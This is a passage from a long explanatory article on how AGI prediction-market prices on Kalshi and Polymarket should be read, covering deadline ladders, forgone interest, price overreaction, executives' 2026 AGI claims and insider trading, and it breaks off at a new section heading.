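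A system that passes all four parts of Metaculus' strong AGI question might still not persuade people that it is AGI. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the market's creator wouldn't feel comfortable calling the system that settles the Metaculus question AGI. He worried that a rigid system could pass every part and still be unable to develop truly new abilities for itself. The market is tiny and depends on one person's opinion.

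## How the deadline in the question changes the odds

The odds depend on the deadline even when the question's writer has settled who must reach the milestone and what counts as reaching it. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 13% chance each year that someone will announce AGI, if no one has already. She should pay 13 cents for a contract that ends in one year, 24 cents for two years, 50 cents for five and 75 cents for ten. A journalist who left out the deadline could report her view as either a 13% or a 75% chance of AGI.

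Readers can easily misread the deadline by a year or more. "By 2030" can mean before 2030 starts or before it ends. On 28 March 2026, PredictMarketCap showed Kalshi's any-company contract at 57% for the first meaning and 62% for the second. The page's title was about an announcement before July 2026, but the first figure below it was the 62% for one before January 2031. Anyone who took that figure as the odds for the title's deadline would have placed the forecast four and a half years too early.

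### Splitting a price into whether and when

Exchanges often list the same event with several deadlines, forming a deadline ladder. On 3 April 2026, Solflare showed Kalshi's odds of OpenAI announcing AGI as 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. An announcement that meets an early deadline also meets every later one, so a later deadline should never have a lower price.

Subtracting each price from the next gives the chance for each period. Traders put 15% on the rest of 2026, 11% on 2027 and 18% on 2028 and 2029 together, which leaves 56% for no announcement before 2030.

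The price for an early deadline combines two judgements, whether the event will happen by the last deadline and how soon it will come if it does. If π is the price for the last deadline and *F*(*d*) the price for an earlier deadline *d*, then

*F*(*d*) = π × *G*(*d*),

where *G*(*d*) is the chance that the event comes by *d*, given that it comes by the last deadline. For 2026, *G* is 0.15 ÷ 0.44 = 0.34. Traders therefore saw a 44% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2030 and, if it did, a 34% chance that it would do so in 2026.

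If the 2026 contract rose from 15 to 30 cents, someone who followed only that contract couldn't tell why. Traders might have doubled their estimate that OpenAI would make the announcement at all, in which case the 2030 contract would also double, from 44 to 88 cents. Or they might have thought the announcement was just as likely but would come sooner, in which case the 2030 contract would stay at 44 cents.

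The three periods have different lengths, so comparing them requires a yearly rate. If *S* is the chance that OpenAI still hasn't announced AGI, the rate over a period is

ln(*S* at the start ÷ *S* at the end) ÷ length in years.

| Period | Chance of an announcement in the period | Chance if none has come earlier | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April to the end of 2026 | 15% | 15% | ln(1 ÷ 0.85) ÷ 0.75 = 0.22 |
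| 2027 | 11% | 11 ÷ 85 = 13% | ln(0.85 ÷ 0.74) ÷ 1 = 0.14 |
| 2028 and 2029 | 18% | 18 ÷ 74 = 24% | ln(0.74 ÷ 0.56) ÷ 2 = 0.14 |

A rate of 0.14 means a 13% chance over a full year, and a rate of 0.22 means a 20% chance. Read literally, the prices imply that if OpenAI hadn't already announced AGI, it was more likely to do so in any given month of 2026 than in any month of the following three years.

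Traders may have believed that, but the evidence is weak. If the 2026 contract had cost 12 cents instead of 15, the rates for 2026 and 2027 would both have been 0.17. The spread alone can add three cents to the price of a cheap contract, and prices in this ladder also jump from day to day.

### Why a price falls when nothing happens

A contract with a fixed deadline loses value as time runs out. At a constant rate of 0.14 a year, a four-year contract is worth 43 cents at the start. If there is still no announcement, it is worth 34 cents after one year, 24 after two and 13 after three. The price falls in this example even though traders remain just as optimistic about the technology's chances in the coming year as they were a year earlier.

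Because less time remains as a deadline approaches, a steady price can mean that traders' expectations have risen. Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 went from 44% on 3 April to 45% on 17 June. If traders' April estimates of when an announcement would come had not changed, ten weeks without one would have lowered the price to about 41%, so they had become slightly more optimistic.

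Contracts for 2026 were cheaper on Polymarket in June than on Kalshi in April, but this doesn't necessarily mean traders had lost confidence. With less time left before the deadline, Kalshi's 15% would have fallen to about 11% by mid-June even if their confidence hadn't changed.

### How much prices reveal about dates

Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, measured how well prices predict whether an event will happen and when. They used all 1.24 billion trades on Polymarket between November 2022 and September 2026. Their deadline ladders all cover events in geopolitical conflicts, such as military strikes and ceasefires, and none covers AI.

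Polymarket claimed an accuracy of 90.4% a month before markets resolved, counting a market as correct if its price was on the right side of 50%. But 74% of its yes-or-no markets resolve No, so someone who always predicted No would be right about those without foreseeing any event. Fan and colleagues therefore measured recall, which here means how often the price was at least 50 cents beforehand for events that did happen.

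Researchers extracted 208 events that happened without a date fixed in advance from 3,686 geopolitical markets. An AI agent searched the web at least twice for the first report of each event that met the market's rules, and the researchers dropped events for which the search results still differed by more than six hours. One day before that first report, 193 of the events had a contract trading, and the price was at least 50 cents for 109 of them, or 56%. A week before, the figure was 43%. For comparison, the researchers used 51 interest-rate decisions by central banks, whose dates are known in advance. Prices a day ahead were right about all 51.

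Recall varied a lot with the type of event. A day ahead, the median price was 97 cents for talks, meetings and phone calls, but only 32 cents for military strikes and for ceasefires. An AGI announcement might be more like the talks, since a company would plan it and people might leak the plan. That is a guess, and OpenAI could be better at keeping a launch secret than two governments are with a summit.

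The American strike on Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how much the deadline matters. A week earlier, Polymarket traders were paying 20 cents for a strike by 28 February, 63 cents for one by 31 March and 75 cents for one by 31 December. They thought a strike was likely that year, but if one did happen by December, they saw only a 27% chance (0.20 ÷ 0.75) that it would come within the week.

That day, 25 contracts with different deadlines were trading. The seven with deadlines before the strike all traded below 50 cents and resolved No. The other 18 resolved Yes, but only eight of them, all with deadlines at the end of March or later, traded above 50 cents. A newspaper could have used the same traders' prices that day to report that a strike was likely or unlikely, depending on which contract it quoted.

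Traders had also expected the strike too early. The contract for a strike by 31 January reached 78 cents on 14 January but paid nothing. The contract for a strike by 28 February was near 60 cents at the end of January and fell to 7 cents the day before the strike, then paid a dollar.

### Scoring the two parts separately

To see how common this was, Fan and colleagues grouped 1,551 contracts into 338 ladders. They scored the 282 ladders that had two or more usable prices on at least one day, treating each day's prices as one forecast of the event's date. The score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability that traders had given to what happened. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, this score splits exactly into a part for whether the event happened and a part for when it happened.

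Suppose OpenAI announces AGI in 2027. Its April ladder gave that year 11%, which is a 44% chance of an announcement before 2030 times a 25% chance that it falls in 2027. The score is

log₂ 0.11 = log₂ 0.44 + log₂ 0.25 = −1.18 − 2.00 = −3.18.

A score closer to zero is better, so most of the loss here comes from the timing part.

The researchers then compared each part with a forecast that lacked the information in question. For timing, the comparison forecast kept the price of the last deadline but spread the event over the remaining days at a constant daily chance. Applied to OpenAI's ladder, it looks like this:

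| Deadline | Kalshi price, 3 April 2026 | Constant daily chance |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15% | 11% |
| Before 2028 | 26% | 24% |
| Before 2030 | 44% | 44% |

The two columns are close, so a reader could work out most of the information about OpenAI in the two earlier prices from the 44% and the dates.

Across the geopolitical ladders, prices carried 0.25 bits of information per ladder per day about whether the event would happen and 0.04 bits about when, so timing made up 13% of the total. This share is uncertain because the ladders came from only 45 separate conflicts, and the uncertainty range for the timing information includes zero.

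Nearly all of the timing information (96%) came from days when traders gave the event at least a 50% chance by the last deadline. When they gave it less than 20%, their prices predicted the date worse than the constant daily chance did. OpenAI's 44% falls between these levels, so if AI ladders behave the same way, the split between 2026, 2027 and the later years is much less reliable than the 44% itself. Nobody has been able to test this yet because no company's announcement has settled an AGI ladder.

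Fan and colleagues also treated the first deadline priced at 50 cents or more as each ladder's predicted date. Of 50 events with suitable prices one day ahead, eight had no such deadline. For the other 42, the predicted date was a median of 18 days after the event, and it was within three days of the event for only 11. Kalshi's April ladder gives no date for OpenAI by this method, because even the contract for 2030 was below 50 cents.

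Traders bet heavily on dates. Fan and colleagues added up gains and losses, counting both as positive amounts, and attributed $836 million to timing and $662 million to whether events happened. They estimate that between 1.4% and 3.8% of the accounts they tested for timing skill actually had it. But tracking what those accounts had bought over the previous day did not improve predictions made from current prices, and neither did tracking new or very large accounts.

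A reader can learn more from the whole ladder of deadlines than from a single contract. Fan and colleagues compared two ways of warning that an event would happen within a week. One used only the contract with the nearest suitable deadline. The other used the whole ladder and assumed a constant daily chance of the event between one deadline and the next. When each method was set to catch half of the events, 21.1% of the single-contract warnings came true, compared with 26.5% of the whole-ladder warnings.

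The same method can estimate odds for deadlines missing from AI ladders. On 3 April 2026, no Kalshi contract covered an announcement by OpenAI within the next twelve months. The 15% for 2026 was too low because it left out the first three months of 2027, and the 26% was too high because it included the rest of that year. Assuming a constant rate during 2027, the estimate is 18%.

### A ladder that broke the rules of probability

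An aggregator's September 2026 snapshot of Kalshi's any-company contracts showed "before October 2028" at 77 cents and "before January 2031" at 46. Those prices can't both be right, since the later contract should cost at least as much as the earlier one. The two errors must add up to at least 31 points, but readers of an article that quoted only one price would not have seen the inconsistency.

At those prices, a trader could have guaranteed a profit by buying Yes on the later deadline for 46 cents and No on the earlier one for 23 cents, a total of 69 cents.

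| When a company first announces AGI | Yes on "before January 2031" pays | No on "before October 2028" pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2028 | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| From October 2028 to the end of 2030 | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Later, or never | $0 | $1 | $1 |

She makes at least 31 cents, minus about 3 cents in fees under the formula given earlier. She gets her dollar by October 2028, because by then either an announcement will have settled the Yes share or the earlier deadline will have passed without one, settling the No share.

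A gap like that should attract traders within minutes, so the likeliest explanation is that nobody could trade at both prices. Many sites show the price of the last trade, which in a thinly traded market may be weeks old and for only a handful of shares. Suppose the last trades were at 77 cents for the October 2028 contract and 46 cents for January 2031, but buyers were now bidding 49 cents and sellers asking 77 for the earlier deadline, with a bid of 46 and an ask of 84 for the later one. A trader would have to pay 84 cents for Yes on the later deadline and 51 cents for No on the earlier one, or $1.35 for a pair that might pay only $1. The midpoints between bid and ask, 63 cents for the earlier deadline and 65 for the later, would be in the right order.

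Checking whether an odd ladder offers a real profit requires the current ask for the later contract, the current bid for the earlier one, and the number of shares available at each price. If only 20 shares were available at the quoted prices, the September trade would have earned about $6.

The smaller inconsistency in March, 51% before April 2028 and 48% before July 2028, offered no guaranteed profit even at the listed prices, because the pair would have cost 97 cents plus about 3.5 cents in fees. Prices can also be implausible when they are in the right order. In the same March ladder, the chance rose by only one point between the deadlines at the start of 2029 and the start of 2030, then by five points over the following year. There is no obvious reason why companies would be so much less likely to announce AGI in 2029 than in 2030.

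Prices are rarely out of order like this in busier markets. In Fan and colleagues' geopolitical ladders, a later deadline was priced more than 2 cents below an earlier one on only 0.6% of days. When this happened, they replaced the out-of-order prices with their average, which for the March pair would give 49.5% for both deadlines. Averaging makes the prices consistent but doesn't show which of the two was wrong.

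### What it costs to wait

When the deadline is distant, correcting a wrong price also ties up money for years. Suppose the true chance of an announcement within four years is 70%, and a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere with no risk. A dollar invested at that rate grows to 1.04⁴ = $1.17 in four years, so a dollar paid out then is worth 1 ÷ 1.17 = 85.5 cents today.

Suppose a trader expects a Yes share to pay an average of 70 cents at the end, and a dollar paid then is worth 85.5 cents now. The Yes share is worth about 0.70 × 85.5 = 60 cents now, so she gains by buying it only if it costs less than that. A No share pays an average of 30 cents, worth about 0.30 × 85.5 = 26 cents now, so she gains by buying No only if it costs less than 26 cents, which happens when Yes costs more than 74 cents. Between about 60 and 74 cents, neither trade beats leaving the money in the bank, so the price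 can stay wrong by several points.

In general, if *q* is the true chance and *D* is today's value of a dollar paid at the deadline, nobody gains by correcting a price between

*q* × *D* and 1 − (1 − *q*) × *D*.

The width of this range is 1 − *D*, whatever the true chance of the event. At 4% interest, the range is about 4 cents wide for a one-year contract and 14.5 cents wide for a four-year one.

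If an event has a true chance of 10% and the contract runs for four years, neither Yes nor No buyers can expect to beat bank interest at prices between 8.5 and 23 cents. For unlikely events, most of this range lies above the true chance. At 20 cents, a sceptic would pay 80 cents for a No share with an average payout of 90 cents, a return of 12.5% over four years, while the bank would pay 17%. Contracts on early AGI can therefore stay overpriced even if most people who have looked at them agree that they are.

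The range is narrower in practice for two reasons. Yes shares pay as soon as the announcement comes, and if that takes two years on average, the lower end in the 70% example rises from 60 to about 65 cents. The upper end stays at 74 because a winning No share never pays before the deadline. Traders can also sell early, so someone who expects others to notice the error soon may not have to wait for the payout.

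### Interest on open positions

An exchange can remove most of the problem by paying interest on money held in bets. In December 2026, Kalshi was paying 3.50% a year on cash and open positions, down from the 4.05% it announced when it introduced the scheme. Kalshi can change the rate at any time. It values positions at the last traded price, so in a market with little trading, the interest may be based on an outdated price.

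If a trader earns 3.5% on her position and could have earned 4% elsewhere, waiting costs her about half a per cent a year. The range in the 70% example then shrinks from 60–74 cents to about 69–71. Kalshi's trading fee, roughly 1.5 cents at that price, becomes a bigger obstacle to trading than the wait.

Interest has just as large an effect on the OpenAI ladder. Without it, a price of 44 cents with almost four years to run would be compatible with any true chance from 35% to 51%. With 3.5% interest, the range narrows to 43% to 45%, so locked-up money is a poor explanation for any large error in Kalshi's prices.

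Forgone interest can't explain the out-of-order prices in September either. Over the two years to October 2028, a trader who earned no interest on her position would pay up to 92.5 cents for a guaranteed dollar, so she would have no reason to trade on a gap of less than 7.5 cents. The gap in September was 31 cents.

Polymarket's terms are much less helpful for questions about AI. In December 2026, it was paying a "holding reward" of 4.00% a year, also variable, but only in markets it had selected. Its list from March 2026 had 13 events, including the 2028 US presidential election and whether Vladimir Putin would leave office before 2027, but none about AI. The brokerage Interactive Brokers offered 3.13% on the market value of forecast contracts in July.

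A sports market shows what can happen without the reward. Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem* reports that, with nine months to wait, the Seattle Seahawks were priced at 8.5% on Kalshi and 10.5% on Polymarket to win the next Super Bowl. Ed Kaim, who wrote it and is building tools for traders in such contracts, thinks Kalshi's price is more reliable and that nobody could profit from correcting Polymarket's.

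The arithmetic supports Kaim. A No share on Polymarket costs 89.5 cents and, if 8.5% is right, pays 91.5 cents on average, a gain of 2 cents. At the 4.384% he uses as the risk-free return, the same money would earn 2.9 cents over nine months. He also argues that traders avoid such markets altogether because they pay no interest. He estimates that $30,000 would have bought every offer on one side of Polymarket's Seahawks market. In its market on JD Vance winning the 2028 election, which does pay interest, moving the price by a tenth of a point took about $600,000. A presidential election would attract more money than a football team anyway, so interest may explain only part of the difference.

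Markets with distant deadlines can be inaccurate even when they use play money. In a 2022 comment on Astral Codex Ten, someone speaking for Manifold, a play-money site, wrote that this happens because locking up money for ten years isn't worth it, and suggested loans to traders as a possible solution.

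## How odds move when AI companies make news

Suppose a contract pays if OpenAI announces AGI by the end of the year, and its price jumps from 13 to 20 cents. OpenAI may have released a much better model than traders expected, so AGI seems closer. Its lawyers may have stopped objecting to the word "AGI", which makes an announcement more likely even without any change in the technology. The exchange may have indicated that it would count a remark on a podcast as an announcement. Or a video clip may have spread online and attracted a few excited buyers, while the existing traders haven't changed their minds.

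Someone who sees only that one price can't tell which of these happened, but other contracts offer clues.

| What changed | Prices that should move | Prices that should hardly move |
|---|---|---|
| AI is more capable than traders thought | Contracts on announcements, test scores and abilities | Contracts whose outcome is already nearly certain |
| OpenAI is more willing to say "AGI" | Contracts on an OpenAI announcement, on every exchange | Contracts on test scores and abilities |
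| One exchange reads its rules more loosely | That exchange's contract | The same bet on another exchange |
| New people are trading | The contract they have heard about, perhaps only for a few days | Almost everything else |

The way an exchange reads its rules can matter a lot after a vague statement. Let *c* be the chance of an unmistakable announcement by the deadline, *u* the chance that there will only be a vague one, and *r* the chance that the exchange counts a vague one. The fair price is

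*c* + *u* × *r*.

If the chance of an unmistakable announcement (*c*) is 10%, the chance of only a vague statement otherwise (*u*) is 15%, and the chance that the exchange counts a vague statement (*r*) is 20%, the fair price of a $1 contract is about 13 cents. If an executive then says something vague, and this doesn't change the chance of an unmistakable announcement, the fair price rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 28 cents. If the exchange rules that the statement doesn't count, and traders expect it to treat later ones the same way, the price drops to 10 cents. Both changes can happen without anyone changing their mind about AI.

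### The AGI claims of 2026

On 23 March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how soon AI could do his job. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, explains that Fridman was using an unusual definition of AGI, an AI that could start a technology company and build it into one worth $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI." He pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company had to last. Keegan, in *Jensen Huang*, reports Huang's example, in which Anthropic's Claude makes a little app, a few billion people pay 50 cents for it, and the business soon closes. Later in the podcast, Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

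Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI in 2026 reportedly rose to 30% after Huang's remark. Polymarket and Kalshi had both priced that event between 11% and 15% in late 2025. But Huang doesn't speak for OpenAI, and his remark revealed little about what AI could do, since he was agreeing with someone else's narrow definition. If it should have moved any price, it was the price of Kalshi's any-company contract for 2026, which cost only about 15 cents in April.

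The rise on Polymarket was probably brief or confined to a few trades. On 3 April, eleven days after the podcast, Solflare showed Kalshi's contract on OpenAI at 15% for the same deadline. Either Polymarket's price had already fallen most of the way back, or nearly the same bet cost twice as much on Polymarket as on Kalshi. By June, Polymarket's price was near 13%.

A small bet can move the price of that contract. According to Struct, 504 people had traded it by June, for a total of $78,000, or about $23 per transaction. Standing offers to buy and sell totaled $9,139. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* lists trades from May in which people bought 15 Yes shares for less than $2, once at 11 cents a share and once at 12. Anyone quoting the last traded price could have reported a one-point change in the chance of an AGI announcement because of one of these bets.

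On Nvidia's earnings call in late August, Huang again said that the company had "achieved AGI" and almost immediately called the milestone "senseless", according to AInauten's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia achieved AGI, again*.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It had said earlier that week that the model was coming, so only the details could surprise traders. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," and Constantin quotes him as saying "I think we're there." Fried reports that Brockman personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

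Three days later, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web noted that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. The day Huang posted, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in which he called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. A trader guessing whether OpenAI would soon make a formal announcement had reason to give more weight to Pachocki, who works there, than to Huang.

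Published prices from the days around these later statements are scarce. Kalshi's any-company contract for "before 2031" rose from 62% in late March to 85% by 17 September. It then reportedly fell to 44% that day and climbed back to 77% the next. The rise from March to September could reflect better models, more talk of AGI or both. With swings that large, it could also partly reflect which trade happened to come last before each price was recorded.

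### What other markets made of Astra

Share prices help separate news about OpenAI from news about AI in general. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that on the first day of trading after Huang's post, CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, rose 15%, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose 2%. Nvidia fell 2%. The analyst Gil Luria said the companies most dependent on OpenAI had gained because Astra put OpenAI back in the lead for the first time in about a year. If prediction market traders agreed, the price of an OpenAI contract should have risen more than that of an any-company contract.

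The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that share prices reflect too many things and that interest rates are a cleaner signal. If people expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, they would want to borrow more and save less, which would push up inflation-adjusted interest rates. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about a point to these rates. Astra's release hardly moved them. Halperin also cited a paper by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point, on average, around major model releases and stayed lower for weeks.

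Halperin thinks this may mean that investors were disappointed by the models. Even very good models can disappoint investors, because a market reacts only to the difference between what people expected and what they got. Likewise, a model that matches what prediction market traders expected gives them no reason to raise the odds of AGI, however impressive it is. The odds may even fall slightly when the model arrives on schedule, if rumours of something better had raised them.

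### Whether the claims counted

The rules, set out earlier, treat the four statements very differently.

| Statement | Polymarket, OpenAI | Kalshi, OpenAI | Kalshi, any company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, 23 March | No, he doesn't represent OpenAI | No | Weak case, since he accepted Fridman's definition and "we" was vague |
| Huang, late August | No | No | Stronger case, if "we" meant Nvidia |
| Brockman, 3 September | Arguable | No, unless OpenAI confirmed it | Weak case, since he gave a personal opinion |
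| Huang, 6 September | No | No | No, he credited OpenAI and not Nvidia |

Huang's muddled claim in August was worth more to holders of Yes shares than his plainest one. He made it on an earnings call, which is an official occasion, and Kalshi's any-company rules cover public companies of any kind. But he limited the claim to "many tasks" and then dismissed the whole idea, so it is hard to call his words an explicit announcement that Nvidia had built AGI.

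Brockman came closest to settling Polymarket's OpenAI contract when he said "I think we're there" at an OpenAI press briefing. The contract accepts an announcement by "an official representative", and as the company's president, Brockman surely qualifies. It is less clear whether his remark counts as an announcement. Siegler recounts that when a reporter asked if it was a formal declaration, Brockman avoided saying yes.

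The contract also allows for "a consensus of credible reporting", but the outlets didn't reach one. Franzen (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era*, wrote that OpenAI said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI. Android Authority reported that OpenAI wasn't officially calling the model AGI. Forlini (2026), writing in Fortune, led with Astra's ability to operate a computer. If most outlets had reported it as Franzen did, holders of Yes shares would have had a much better argument, even though Brockman's words would have been the same.

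Kalshi evidently didn't accept any of the four statements as an AGI announcement under its any-company rules. If it had, Yes shares would have paid $1 and trading would have stopped, but people were still trading the "before 2031" contract on 18 September. There seem to be no reports of Polymarket settling its OpenAI contract because of these statements, or of a formal dispute.

By early December, the 2026 contracts have less than four weeks left. If traders still expected an OpenAI announcement at the rate implied by Kalshi's 15% odds in April, a Yes contract would be worth less than 2 cents. A price well above that would mean traders expect an announcement very soon, they think the exchange may still count something OpenAI has already said, or nobody has bothered to sell.

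### How much movement is too much

A price that jumps to 30% and falls back looks like an overreaction. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a test for this, based on the fact that changes in a rational forecast should be unpredictable. If traders could tell today that tomorrow's price would probably be higher, they should already have bought.

Let *p* be the price now, in dollars, and *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ all the changes from now until the contract pays either $1 or nothing. The changes add up to the final payout minus *p*. Since no change helps to predict the next, the products of different changes average out to zero, and only the squares remain:

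E[*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₙ²] = E[(payout − *p*)²].

The payout is $1 with probability *p* and $0 otherwise, so the right-hand side is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

However the news arrives, the squared price changes in a well-priced contract should add up, on average over its whole life, to its starting price in dollars times one minus that price. This total is 0.113 for a contract that starts at 13 cents, and at most 0.25, for one that starts at 50 cents.

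Suppose a product launch has a 15% chance of moving the price from 13% to 30%, and otherwise moves it to 10%. The average price after the launch is still 13%. The expected squared change at the launch is 0.15 × 0.17² + 0.85 × 0.03² = 0.005. The expected sum of squared changes after the launch is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 if the price rises to 30% and 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 if it falls to 10%, or 0.108 on average. Adding the 0.005 from the launch gives 0.113.

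If a contract goes from 13% to 33% and back, its squared price changes add up to 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.08. That is about 70% of the total expected over the contract's entire life, yet traders are as uncertain as when they started. With Polymarket's reported March peak of 30% instead of 33%, the sum would be about 0.06.

Kalshi's "before 2031" contract moved much more. A fall from 85% to 44% and a rise to 77% use

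0.41² + 0.33² = 0.168 + 0.109 = 0.28.

For a contract that starts at 85%, the expected lifetime total is 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.13. This contract's total was more than twice that after only two days, and it exceeded the expected lifetime total for a contract at any starting price.

### Why one contract can't settle it

The formula gives an average over many contracts, and a rational forecast can sometimes move far more. Suppose a share *w* of well-priced contracts that start at 85% fall to 44% at some point. Of those, 56% must end as No. Only 15% of all the contracts end as No, so 0.56 × *w* can't exceed 0.15, and *w* is at most 27%. By the same reasoning, at most 0.44 ÷ 0.77 = 57% of the contracts that fall to 44% can later reach 77%. So up to 15% of well-priced contracts (57% of 27%) could follow the same path as Kalshi's.

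If the odds are unbiased, the chance of a swing like the one in March, from 13% to 30% and back, is at most 35%. Such a swing is unremarkable, and someone who follows several AGI contracts should expect to see one. People are also likely to test a contract because it moved, which makes any single case look worse than it is. A proper test would include every AGI contract, even those that barely moved, and compare the average movement with the average fall in uncertainty.

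A reversal doesn't prove that the first move was a mistake. Astral Codex Ten describes a market on what Anthropic will be worth when it goes public. The estimate fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion when the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, then rose again after a day or two. Traders may have panicked, or they may have learned in the meantime that the designation would do less damage than they had feared.

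Kalshi's odds of an AGI announcement over the next four years roughly halved on a Thursday in September and recovered most of the loss on the Friday. The speed of this swing is suspicious, because it is hard to think of news that would justify both moves. A false rumour might, but a thin order book is a simpler explanation. The same contract also traded below one with an earlier deadline that month, which again points to stale or isolated trades.

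If a site shows the last traded price, that price can jump even when nobody has learned anything and the offers haven't changed. Suppose buyers are bidding 46 cents and sellers are asking 84, as in the earlier example of a thin market. A small sale moves the displayed price from 84 to 46, and a small purchase moves it back to 84. The squares of those two changes add up to 2 × 0.38² = 0.29, slightly more than the September swing.

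With a spread of 3 cents, each jump between the bid and the ask adds only 0.0009 to the sum of squared price changes, but 126 jumps would add as much as a 13-cent contract should accumulate over its life. The test should therefore use the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask. This removes the jumps, though a trader who buys all the cheap offers in a thin book will still move the midpoint.

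### Basketball prices that move too little

The best measurements of how prediction markets respond to news come from sport and show the opposite error. In *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, Angelini and De Angelis (2026) matched minute-by-minute Kalshi prices with records of 1,438 professional basketball games played between April 2025 and May 2026. Basketball suits this kind of study because the news is public, arrives at a known time and has a measurable effect on a team's chances.

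The researchers built a statistical model as a benchmark. It estimates each team's chance of winning from the score, the time left, the price before the game and a few other facts. They fitted it on some games and applied it to others, so it couldn't memorise results. It was exactly as accurate as Kalshi's live prices. They then compared the two minute by minute.

Prices moved in the right direction. When a team took the lead, its price rose by 4.5 points on average within the minute. But prices moved by only about 0.64 points for each point of change in the benchmark, and by 0.51 points in close games near the end.

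A poor benchmark could produce the same result. If the model's estimate jumps by 10 points when the true chance has changed by 6, traders who move the price by 6 are right. Angelini and De Angelis therefore checked whether prices later caught up, and found that they partly did. A 10-point gap between the change in the benchmark and the change in the price predicted that the price would move another 2 points over the next five minutes.

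The price keeps adjusting after its first move, which suggests a smaller error than 0.64 does. After a 10-point change in the benchmark, the price moves 6.4 points at once, leaving a gap of 3.6 points. It closes a fifth of that gap, or 0.7 points, in the next five minutes, for a total move of about 7 points. Some of the remaining gap may come from traders who are still too slow, and some from factors the model leaves out, such as player injuries. The researchers also report a larger catch-up of 4.6 points after subtracting later changes in the benchmark, but benchmark errors that soon reverse would inflate that figure.

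Trying to profit from the delay by buying at the ask and selling at the bid a few minutes later would have lost money on average, because the spread was larger than the price increase.

A slow reaction also lowers the movement that the test measures, because the test adds up squared price changes. A 10-point change in one step adds 0.01, while the same change in steps of 6.4 and 3.6 points adds 0.0054. A set of contracts could therefore pass the test because overreactions to some news offset slow reactions to the rest.

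Prices fell further behind the benchmark when few people were trading. In busy markets, prices adjusted quickly to dramatic events, such as a lead change, but in thin markets they fell further short after a dramatic event than after an ordinary one. Traders had presumably seen the basket, but there were too few traders or offers to move the price all the way.

AGI contracts are more thinly traded than most basketball markets, so the price of a single contract may overreact to some news and underreact to other news. A buyer with a few hundred dollars can push the price up after an uninformative podcast, and a real advance can leave it unchanged for days because nobody is trading. There is no benchmark to show which error has occurred. A statistical model can use thousands of earlier games to estimate how a three-point shot changes a team's chances, but there is no comparable record of AGI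 announcements.

### Employees who know the release date

Some traders may learn AI companies' news before it is public. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new large language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them, according to The Information. That added to suspicions that people at OpenAI and Google were betting on their own employers' plans.

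The winnings alone don't prove that a bettor works at OpenAI. Somebody wins every bet, and people who follow AI closely can sometimes guess a launch date from rumours. Polymarket publishes each account's trades, so reporters could add up the profits, but an account's name may be only a long string of letters and numbers, and outsiders may not be able to tell who placed the bets.

Companies have long banned employees from trading shares on confidential information, and The Information reported that more of them were making sure the ban covered prediction markets too. Kalshi's any-company AGI contract has a similar ban, and people who buy Kalshi's OpenAI contract through Solflare must accept a list of trading prohibitions. These rules are easier to enforce on an exchange that knows its customers' names, as regulated exchanges like Kalshi generally do.

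Insiders make a price more accurate in one respect. If an employee knows that her company will release a model on Thursday, she will buy Yes until the price is close to a dollar, and everyone else can see the new price. Economists who defend insider trading usually make this argument.

Insider trading costs the people who post standing offers money. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the answer is Yes, which has a 50% chance. One order in ten comes from an insider who knows the outcome, and the other nine are equally likely to be purchases or sales. If the answer is Yes, 55 of every 100 orders will be purchases. If it is No, 45 will be. So when a purchase arrives, the chance of Yes is 55%, and anyone who sells for less than 55 cents loses money on average. By the same logic, nobody should bid more than 45 cents, which leaves a spread of 10 cents.

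A wider spread discourages other traders, including those who have worked out something useful from public information. A large market can probably withstand this. The Information reported that people had bet nearly $10 million in a single week on the release date of OpenAI's latest model, so $13,000 for four suspicious accounts was about 0.1% of that amount. An AGI contract with $9,000 of standing offers might lose most of them if the traders who made them began to suspect that OpenAI's staff were trading.

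Insiders would also have less to add to markets on distant milestones than to markets on product launches. An employee may know a launch date a week or two ahead, so her trades can make the price more accurate in the final days. She doesn't know whether OpenAI will announce AGI by the end of 2029, because the company hasn't decided. She may know whether its lawyers allow the word "AGI", which would help her price a contract on the announcement, but she would learn little from it about the technology.

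An insider might also be able to *cause* the event. Suppose someone who can speak for OpenAI buys 5,000 Yes shares at an average of 15 cents, for $750, then tells a reporter that the company has created AGI. If Polymarket counts the statement, the shares pay $5,000. A senior executive would be unlikely to risk a career for that, but "an official representative" could include a much more junior spokesperson. A contract on when a system first passes a given test is harder to exploit this way, because someone has to build a system that passes.

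## How far a price can stand for traders' average belief

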